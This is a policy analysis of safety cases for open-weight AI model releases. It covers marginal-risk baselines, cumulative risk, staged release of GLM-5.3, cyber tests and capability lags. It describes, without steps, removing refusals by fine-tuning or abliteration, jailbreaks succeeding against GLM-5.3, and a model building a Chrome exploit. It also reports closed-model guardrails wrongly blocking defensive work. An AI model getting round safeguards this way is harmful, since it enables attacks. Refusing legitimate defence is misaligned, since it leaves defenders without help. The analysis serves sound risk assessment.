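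The smaller version of the model is a good test of this premise. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 276 billion parameters and an overall score of 40 on a general index, compared with 41 for Inkling. In its most compact form, the smaller model can run on one high-end processor, while Inkling needs four of the same type. Within about two weeks, much the same general ability became considerably cheaper to run. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, also scores 40. For general ability at least, the published figures support the company's claim that the release did not broaden access much.

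#### What the company published

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with five other open-weight models. At least one of the five scored higher than Inkling on every general test of text or images in the card, which makes the company's conclusion plausible. The card also gives scores for refusing harmful requests. Inkling scored 78.0% on one set of adversarial prompts, and the other five scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. These scores measure safeguards that anyone can remove, so they are weak evidence of worst-case capability.

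Neither the card nor the company's longer account gives scores on weapons or cyberattack tests, for Inkling or its rivals. They don't specify which rivals the company used in those tests, how large a difference would have counted as material, or how much training the compliant versions received. The outside testers' findings appear only in the company's summary. There are good reasons to keep the questions in a weapons test secret, but a company can still publish aggregate scores, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

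Without these figures, a reader has to infer Inkling's dangerous abilities from its general ones. That inference is doubtful if, as Thinking Machines itself suspects, much dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents in the training data and does not automatically accompany general intelligence. A model that trails its rivals on general tests could then still surpass them in dangerous biology knowledge because its developer filtered the data less strictly.

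The Inkling card also lacks audio scores for rival open-weight models. The card for Inkling-Small gives them for only one, MiMo V2.5, which scored 30.4% on a test where Inkling scored 56.6%. Inkling produces only text, so it can't imitate a voice, and skill at understanding audio isn't dangerous in itself. But the published figures suggest that audio is where Inkling adds most to what is already available, and the company doesn't explain how it decided that the addition was harmless.

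### Which baseline to use

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares the model with. Suppose an attacker can complete 42% of some harmful task with a new open-weight model. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the attacker has now | Share of the task completed | Addition from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 32 percentage points |
| A hosted model with safeguards | 18% | 24 percentage points |
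| The best existing open-weight model | 40% | 2 percentage points |

All three comparisons are correct, but a developer that reports only the last will appear to have released a harmless model.

A comparison with web search shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those results may not apply to later models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

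If the baseline is a hosted model, the developer has to estimate what attackers can get past its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are intrinsically safer, because their safeguards also fail. But assuming that the safeguards do nothing is also a mistake. In its biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what attackers could obtain by tricking the model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. That is reasonable for judging whether gpt-oss was below the danger threshold, but as a baseline for marginal risk it would overstate what was already available, because the public never had that version of o3.

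Existing open-weight models are the most relevant baseline for predicting what one more release will change, since attackers can modify them in the same ways. However, their developers may have tested them poorly or not at all. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises basing release decisions on this "moving target", and notes that within weeks of one such release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

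*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline is the technology people had before modern AI systems, for instance in 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use. Reporting both figures would be better still, because the pre-AI figure can help readers judge whether the total risk is acceptable, and the post-AI figure can help them judge what the release would change.

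### Whether the rivals were also fine-tuned

The second premise requires treating the models equally, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. It put its own model through hostile fine-tuning but tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without any. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do in the worst case.

Let G be the score of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, U the score of a rival as released, and W the score the rival would reach after the same fine-tuning. Then

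G − U = (G − W) + (W − U)

The gap OpenAI measured, G − U, is larger than the true gap, G − W, by W − U, the improvement the rival would have gained. If G is 60, U is 50 and W is 57, the measured gap is 10 points and the true gap is 3. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss adds, which makes OpenAI's claim of a small marginal risk more credible.

Unequal treatment can make the added danger look too large and the existing danger look too small in the same study. Anyone who used OpenAI's figures for the rival models to judge how dangerous open-weight models already were would underestimate the danger.

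The results were also less uniform than the overall conclusion suggests. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench it was significantly better than all the rivals, but so was gpt-oss before the hostile fine-tuning, so the extra training can't fully explain the lead. The lead matters because OpenAI's inability argument rested mainly on weakness at troubleshooting, and gpt-oss came closer to the experts there than any rival OpenAI tested.

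SecureBio tested only one of the three rival models, DeepSeek R1-0528. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the baseline changed while OpenAI was still comparing gpt-oss with it.

Thinking Machines does not state whether it removed the rival models' refusals before comparing those models with the compliant versions of Inkling. If it did, the comparison was fair in that respect. If it did not, refusals would have lowered the rivals' scores, and a finding that Inkling was no better would be especially strong. Either way, the comparison would not show which model gains most from training on dangerous tasks. A model that scores the same as its rivals today could improve more with such training.

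### How small additions accumulate

Suppose existing open-weight models create a 0.05% yearly chance of catastrophe, the danger threshold is 0.1%, and reviewers approve any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. Each new model raises it by exactly that much. After n releases the risk is

Rₙ = 0.05% × 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Marginal test | Total against the 0.1% threshold |
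|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.050% | 0.055% | Passes | Below |
| 4th | 0.067% | 0.073% | Passes | Below |
| 7th | 0.089% | 0.097% | Passes | Below |
| 8th | 0.097% | 0.107% | Passes | Above |

The eighth model takes the total risk over the threshold, although it passes the same test as the other seven. If developers release one such model a month and reviewers apply only the marginal test, the risk after two years is almost ten times what it was at the start. The figures are invented, but risk grows exponentially whenever the permitted increase is a fixed percentage of a baseline that includes all earlier releases.

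*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason. It accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but opposes basing an open-weight release only on a comparison with the developer's previous one.

Measurement error makes the problem harder to notice. On a test as short as TroubleshootingBench, a reviewer would probably treat a three-point gain as noise, even though five such gains in a row would add up to 15 points. Comparing each model with a fixed reference model from several years ago would reveal the trend.

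Releasing an open-weight model can also help other developers build later ones, an effect that a comparison made on the day of release can't measure. The Indian Express reports that Thinking Machines used other open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, to help generate some of Inkling's early training data.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk, to avoid a "boiling frog" scenario in which nobody reacts to a gradual change. It adds that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example, defenders could keep the total below 0.1% if they reduced the existing risk as fast as new releases increased it, but someone would have to measure the total to confirm this.

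The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to review cumulative trends periodically. It also recommends lighter measures for models well below the best closed ones, a threshold that rises as closed models improve. An open-weight model that would have needed intensive testing one year might qualify for lighter measures the next. The framework's fixed red lines should prevent the worst outcome, as long as reviewers apply them to every model, however it compares with the best closed ones.

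### Whether withholding one model would help

The best defence of the marginal test is that it fits the developer's decision. The developer cannot control the existing risk B and can only decide whether to add M. If equally capable models are already public, withholding another one deprives researchers and small firms of its benefits, while attackers download a different model.

The argument that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available is sound for one release, but it fails as a policy for all of them. Suppose five developers have published equally capable models and an attacker needs only one. Each model adds no risk, because the attacker could use any of the other four. Yet the danger would not exist if all five developers had withheld their models. The risks added by each model therefore don't sum to the total risk, and no developer can find the total by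 examining only what its own model adds.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total were 10%, each developer would contribute at least 1%, which is not negligible. That reasoning works when each developer creates a separate danger, such as its own model escaping control, but not when public models are interchangeable, because one developer's contribution can then be close to zero. The post is more convincing on cooperation, where it argues that judging each developer separately normalises a collective choice to accept a risk that nobody should accept.

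The defence also applies only when equally capable models are already public. If two developers each have an equally capable unreleased model and each expects the other to publish, neither can count the other's model in the baseline. The first to publish adds the full risk, and the other might never have published.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers the related case of a company that weakens its safeguards because its rivals have weaker ones. Doing so would leave the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Accidents such as harmful medical advice probably increase with the number of users, so a popular model can add to them even if its rivals are no safer. Standards could also collapse suddenly if one company's decision led many others to follow.

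A fixed limit on total risk also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, notes that fixed historical standards are clear and consistent but could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Comparisons with current models avoid this problem but permit "risk creep". The Forum considers the choice between them an open question.

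The marginal test can't be enough on its own for a safety case. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI believe that gpt-oss posed a small marginal risk, but they call for developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could gradually reach the High or even the Critical level in OpenAI's framework without any single release being a clear leap. OpenAI tried to meet that requirement with its comparison to o3. Thinking Machines published no equivalent for weapons or cyberattacks.

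The hardest case is when public models have already crossed the threshold. A cap on total risk can't remove those models, and one more release might make almost no difference. A developer could then argue honestly that publishing would do some good and little further harm. That argument might justify publishing in an unsafe situation, but the developer could not present it as evidence that the model is safe.

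## Staged release and the state of society's defences

Anyone can run a published model anywhere, so a safety case for one has to include the claim that hospitals, banks, laboratories and governments can withstand the misuse the model makes possible. A model that finds software flaws does less harm where operators install fixes within days than where they take months. A developer can therefore argue that defences are already good enough for a release, or hold the model back until they are.

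### Four dimensions and three zones

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* builds this idea into the release decision. Concordia AI and Z.AI judge a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the field of use, the regulations that apply and the oversight available.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. It covers attackers of every level of skill, and also human error and faults in the model.
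- Enabling capability is the model's worst-case capability. Abilities whose absence would most directly prevent the harm get particular attention.
- Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years, if society can absorb more risk by then.

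They write of the resilience of "the receiving society", in the singular, but a published model reaches every society at once. One country's well-defended hospitals do little to protect its neighbours. A cautious developer would therefore have to judge resilience by the least prepared places where an attacker could cause severe harm.

The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and the versions people might make from it, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and watch for problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that distribute the model take further measures, and the developer restricts or stages the release. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and its developer suspends the release until someone re-evaluates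 the model.

The framework has no numerical scale for resilience, no formula for combining the dimensions and no numerical threshold at which a model moves from green to yellow. Two careful reviewers could both follow it and put the same model in different zones. This leaves a lot of discretion to the developer, and Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. The framework is still useful as a list of questions, but a developer that cites it in a safety case has to supply the missing thresholds and defend them.

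### What each stage can show

In a staged release, the developer first gives access to vetted testers, then opens a monitored hosted service to the public, and publishes the weights last, if at all. Thinking Machines proposes widening access at each stage "only when the evidence supports it". A model held back today may become safer to publish as society's defences improve.

The first stage shows what skilled people can make the model do, and gives defenders time to use it before attackers can. Thinking Machines compares this with responsible disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it before publishing it. Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports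 that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But vetted testers are a small group whom the developer chose because they mean no harm, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many other people would misuse the model.

Thinking Machines would add two steps for vetted users. Some could fine-tune the model on the provider's servers, for instance to build tools that detect attacks. Safety researchers could examine the weights directly, which would let them remove the refusals and measure what the model can do without them. These steps produce some evidence about derivatives, but only about those that well-meaning people make under supervision. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending the first step.

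Monitored public access shows how people actually try to misuse a model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of people who used Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could discover this, ban the accounts and improve its safeguards partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

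A developer cannot learn about derivatives from ordinary hosted use, because users of the service cannot change the weights. Hosted use is also a poor guide to how much misuse will follow publication, because an attacker who knows that the weights will be published in two weeks can wait and then work in private. Low misuse during the trial may only mean that the people the developer most needs to know about stayed away.

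Once the weights are public, any researcher can test the model, but the developer can use the results only for its next release.

Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. Its rule is hard to apply until it settles these questions, because a developer can nearly always find some evidence for going ahead. Before each stage begins, a reviewer would want to see written conditions for stopping.

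### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay publishing the weights for about two weeks. In a statement quoted by traeai, the company cited "clear dual-use risks" and said that selected security partners would evaluate the model first. An outside commentator quoted by the journalists Baptista and Chen saw this as a sign that risk management for open weights was becoming more sophisticated in China.

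The concern was cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes all the gains to later training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the new cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if the training worked better than planned. The difference matters for a safety case because a developer that deliberately trains an ability could leave that training out of a model it plans to publish.

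CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.AI screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, trained it to reject malicious tasks and planned to limit its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent requirement by OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations register before using their models most capable of exploiting software.

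Concordia AI and Z.AI write that vetted partners tested the model before wider access opened through the API, but My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was already available through Z.AI's coding products and API at launch. If that is right, partner testing and API access overlapped, and the partners' findings could not have informed the decision to open the service.

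Z.AI published the weights in late August, about when it had said it would. By early September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month. It also listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 that store the weights at lower precision.

The model card reports many capability scores but no safety test results. It does not say what the security partners found or which findings would have stopped the release. Z.AI may have had good answers on both points. But before the evaluation was complete, it had already announced how long the delay would be, so the release appears to have depended more on the waiting period than on the results.

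The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release without saying which zone the model was in. It prescribes staging for the yellow zone and full publication for the green zone, so something should have reduced the risk during the two weeks between them. Society's defences can't have changed much in that time, and any improvement to the model's refusals would last only until someone removed them.

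### Anthropic's report and the outside tests

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conceded that the model's capabilities could also help defenders.

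Results from two other organisations help check these claims. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the model on 17 September. The security research firm Irregular ran simulated attacks, described in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The table compares their results with those of the two developers.

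| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Average coverage score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real flaws | 54.4% | 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 78.0% for the best Anthropic model tested |
| Anthropic | Complete working attacks on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Full hijacks of a program, on an internal test | 4% of 100 tasks | None for GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 |
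| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a different set |
| CAISI | Overall cyber capability | The most capable open-weight model so far | About four months behind leading US models |

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the detailed figures from Anthropic's tests. The gap between 50 and 56 successes is 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.3 points, so the test does not distinguish GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview dates from April. Z.AI found GLM-5.3 well behind a later Anthropic model, which is consistent with Anthropic's result and with CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag.

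The results support Anthropic's claim that a strong attacking tool is now freely available, but not a claim that it equals the best closed models. They also make it difficult to argue that the release adds little risk beyond that of existing models, since GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench.

Anthropic's emphasis on lax safeguards is less convincing. Irregular's testers reported that the model refused none of their offensive tasks, so its safeguards were certainly weak. But Anthropic's researchers also used a technique called abliteration to make a version with weakened refusals that still performed most normal tasks, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models when it searched Hugging Face for "abliterated". Stronger refusals would mainly have deterred people who would not look for a modified version.

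Cost could limit the danger for a while. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, points out that running GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power. However, when Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw, the model combined the two flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

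Both companies have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as Ahmed notes, plans to offer its shares to the public, so it benefits if customers think a cheap open-weight rival is dangerous. Z.AI sells coding products and hosted access, and a popular free model attracts customers to both. It also has an interest in its share price, which KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* followed through the GLM releases. CAISI sells no models, though it belongs to a government that regards China as a competitor in AI. Given these interests, it matters that Z.AI's own scores, Irregular's tests and CAISI's assessment all point to a large improvement. The two developers disagree mainly about whether publishing the model was a good idea.

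CAISI and Anthropic both reported after the weights were public. The same tests in early August could have informed the decision.

### The case that open weights help defenders

Z.AI presented the release as a gain for security. According to Axios, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield." It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and argued that small security teams should not depend on a few closed providers for advanced tools.

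More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had made a similar argument in a public letter in July 2026. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" from open weights but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to threats, and that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Like NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft have a commercial interest, since both rent out computing power.

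Their best example was the attack on Hugging Face that month. The guardrails on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, one of which Axios identifies as GLM-5.2.

This case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders during an attack, but weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. A closed provider could verify security teams in advance and give them a version that doesn't refuse, although this would not help a small organisation that first needed help during an attack. Hugging Face also managed with a model less capable than GLM-5.3, so the case does not show that defenders needed GLM-5.3 to be public.

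A few days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the related claim that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards. He wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

#### Attackers may act before anyone installs the fix

The main objection to the defensive argument is that defence can take longer than attack. A defender has to find a flaw, report it, wait for a fix and get every affected organisation to install it, while an attacker needs only one working attack before the last organisation installs the fix. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted that models like Mythos would shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase. Anthropic's $20.40 attack on Chrome illustrates how that could happen.

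A simple model shows why speed matters so much. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable systems install a fix in each period of h days. The share still exposed t days after the fix appears is

U(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Suppose half of the remaining exposed systems install a fix every seven days. If attackers need two weeks to build an attack, 25% of systems are still exposed when it is ready. If a model cuts the attackers' time to eight hours, 97% are still exposed. Doubling the defenders' speed would only lower that to 94%. To get back to 25%, half of the remaining systems would have to install the fix every four hours. Few hospitals could do that, since they have to check that an update won't break their equipment.

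However, the calculation covers only flaws that are already public. If defenders find a flaw first and fix it quietly, attackers may never get to use it, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. Z.AI reports that its models found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. Finding them is a benefit if the projects' maintainers can keep up with the fixes.

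My Big Plunge reports that only 53 of these findings were public when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, with the rest under embargo while Z.AI notified the projects. Maintainers often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, so we can't tell from this figure how many were still unfixed. About two weeks later, anyone could download the weights and search the same projects. Handling the other 2,383 findings in those two weeks would have meant handling about 170 a day.

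Closed developers effectively create a longer delay for everyone, which defenders can use to prepare if they get each new ability first. The delay lasts until an open-weight model catches up, which took a little under five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts the lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable in cybersecurity as a closed model from February. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare than they did a year ago, and Z.AI's two weeks add little to it.

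### Measurements that would decide between them

Researchers could test claims made by both sides. The most direct test would measure how long attackers take to build a working attack, with and without the open-weight model, and compare those times with how long different kinds of organisation take to install fixes. An average across organisations would not be enough, because if banks patch within a day and water companies take three months, the release may be tolerable for banks but disastrous for water companies.

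Researchers also need to know how often two people using the same model find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders find and fix 400, and attackers later find 400 using the same model. If the two searches are independent, about 240 of the attackers' discoveries will still be unfixed. If the model leads both groups to the same 400, all of them will already be fixed. A large overlap makes a head start very valuable, but it also makes publishing the model early more dangerous, because attackers will quickly rediscover the flaws defenders have found but not yet fixed. Two teams could measure the overlap by searching the same software separately and comparing their lists.

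Z.AI could provide some of the evidence from its ledger of findings. For each flaw, it could report when the maintainers received the warning, when they published a fix, and whether both happened before the weights became public. Since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, Anthropic could do the same for the 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing.

To test the Hugging Face argument, someone would have to measure how often closed models refuse legitimate defensive work, and how long a verified team waits for access to a version that doesn't refuse. Open weights add little for those teams if the wait is usually an hour, but they add a lot if it is a week, or if small organisations can't get verified at all.

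Investigators should also record which models attackers use. Axios reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, but one case cannot show whether such attacks are increasing or whether the attackers could have used something else. Any count will be incomplete because people can run open-weight models privately, but a developer could still use the count to decide whether to release its next model's weights. It could commit in advance to keeping them private if attacks using its previous model have risen faster than organisations have learned to stop them.

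## Whether the argument can succeed for less capable models

GLM-5.3 is one of the strongest open-weight models, and its developer would struggle to argue that it lacks dangerous abilities. Most published models are much weaker. For some of them, a developer may be able to show that nothing anyone did to the model after release could make it dangerous.

This inability argument has to satisfy a condition in each dangerous field:

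c + e + g < D

Here c is the measured worst-case capability, e is an allowance for test error, g is an allowance for later improvement, and D is the danger threshold. The gap between c and D is the safety margin, which has to be larger than e and g together. All four must be on the same scale, such as the score on a set of laboratory or hacking tasks. A model can meet the condition in biology and fail it in cybersecurity, so one overall capability score isn't enough.

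### What the margin has to cover

The developer measures c after hostile fine-tuning, with tools attached and the refusals removed.

A model can fail a test by chance. If its true success rate at a dangerous task were 3%, it would still fail 100 attempts in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After 100 straight failures, the developer can therefore claim with about 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. It would need more attempts to claim a lower rate, and no number of attempts would establish that the rate is zero.

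Tests can also be biased, and repeating them doesn't remove the bias. AISI says its cyber tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. A developer could get some idea of the bias by having several teams work independently to raise the model's score, then checking how far the best team's score exceeds the others.

Later improvement, g, is how much other people improve the model after the tests, through better scaffolding, better prompts or further training. The developer has to forecast it, so it is usually the least certain of the four terms.

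The threshold can also change. Concordia AI and Z.AI make it depend on how much harm society can absorb, so D would fall if, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA stopped checking their orders. A cautious developer would use the lowest value it expects D to take while copies of the model are still in use.

### Why a year's buffer is too short

The hypothetical safety case in Buhl and colleagues includes buffers for two later sources of improvement: a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and additional training with over 10% of the compute used for pre-training. Once improvements exceed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

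That rule is reasonable for the hosted model in their sketch, because the provider can shut the service down if it can't write a convincing new case. Once a model's weights are published, the publisher can't shut it down.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model scores 20 on a scale where the danger threshold is 50, the allowance for test error is 10, and better scaffolding adds 8 points a year. After one year the total is 38, so the model passes with a one-year buffer. The total reaches 50 after two and a half years, when people may still be using the model and nobody can withdraw it.

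The gains may well level off before then, because scaffolding can only use abilities that the weights support. To rely on this, a developer would need evidence of where the gains stop. It could take a model of similar size from 2023, apply the best fine-tuning and scaffolding of 2026, and compare the result with what testers could get from the same weights when they were new. This would measure g for one model over three years, and would be a better basis for a forecast than a year's trend in new models' scores, which mixes improvements in scaffolding with improvements in the weights.

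The training buffer has a different problem, which is that a fixed percentage of pre-training compute protects least against changes to the models that were cheapest to train. In the sketch, 10% is 10²⁵ operations, which few attackers could afford. For gpt-oss-120b, 10% of the estimated $6.3 million training cost is $630,000, less than the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker. For a model that cost $100,000 to train, 10% is $10,000, which many individuals could pay. The developer of a small model should instead set the buffer at the amount a determined attacker might spend, even if that is many times the original training cost.

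### Why open weights need a lower threshold

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers should treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than they would a hosted model. The framework's reasons are that people run open-weight models in more varied and permissive settings, and that more kinds of people can modify and misuse them.

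Suppose 1,000 people a year each make one attempt at an attack using a model, and each attempt that gets past the provider's safeguards has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. If the model is hosted and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year. If the weights are public and nothing stops the attempts, it is 0.1. For the open-weight model to match the hosted model's risk, each attempt must have only a one-in-100,000 chance of success.

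How much lower the threshold for open weights has to be depends on how quickly the chance of a successful attack rises with capability. If scoring five points higher on the test makes an attack ten times likelier to succeed, the threshold should be five points lower. Few developers know this relationship for their own tests, which may be why the framework gives no figure.

The framework compares a hosted model as its provider deploys it with an open-weight model as its developer releases it. If the developer has measured worst-case capability, c already includes the effect of removing the refusals, so lowering D for that reason would count the same danger twice. The developer should still lower D for the loss of monitoring, account checks and bans, which no test of the weights can measure.

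The framework also suggests that thresholds for open-weight models could rise over time if the people who use them get better at finding and reporting threats. That could help with a later release, but a developer can't count on it for the present one, which can't be reversed if the improvement never comes.

### Whether an attacker would choose a weak model

A developer could argue that g has a practical upper limit, even though anyone can keep improving a model for years. Beyond some point, nobody would bother, because an attacker who wants a dangerous model does better to start from a stronger one than to keep working on a weak one.

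The earlier discussion of safeguards compared r, the resources an attacker needs to make a released model dangerous, with a, the resources needed for the attacker's next best option. For a weak model, r is high because the attacker has to add a lot of capability, and a is low if a stronger open-weight model is available. When r is greater than a, the attacker has no reason to use the weak model. But what this shows about the weak model's safety depends on the stronger model.

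Suppose careful testers have shown that nobody could bring a strong model up to the danger threshold at a realistic cost. If another model is less capable in the same field and no easier to improve, nobody could make it dangerous at such a cost either. This argument for safety is sound, and it saves work because one thorough assessment of a strong model could support the release of many weaker ones.

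Now suppose the stronger model can already reach the threshold. Attackers will still ignore the weak model, so releasing it adds almost no risk. But the developer is now making a marginal-risk argument, which can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

In both situations, the developer has to show that the stronger model is the better starting point for an attacker. It might not be if the weaker model runs on a laptop while the stronger one needs a rack of processors, or if the stronger model's developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. A model with a lower overall score can also be better in the one field the attacker cares about. The stronger model will stay available, since nobody can recall published weights. An argument that relied on a hosted model would be less secure because the provider could withdraw it.

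This reasoning doesn't apply to the strongest open-weight model, since attackers have nothing better to start from. Its developer has to account for every improvement people might make until a stronger model replaces it.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Developers and governments often describe open-weight models by how far they are behind the best closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. These findings are reassuring only if the best closed models are still close to the danger threshold, because if they are far above it, a model well behind them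 can still be dangerous.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

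AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from it. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer exercises.

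More recent estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models differ. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity to assess GLM-5.3, which CAISI had put only about four months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model's score and the first open-weight model to match it.

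| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
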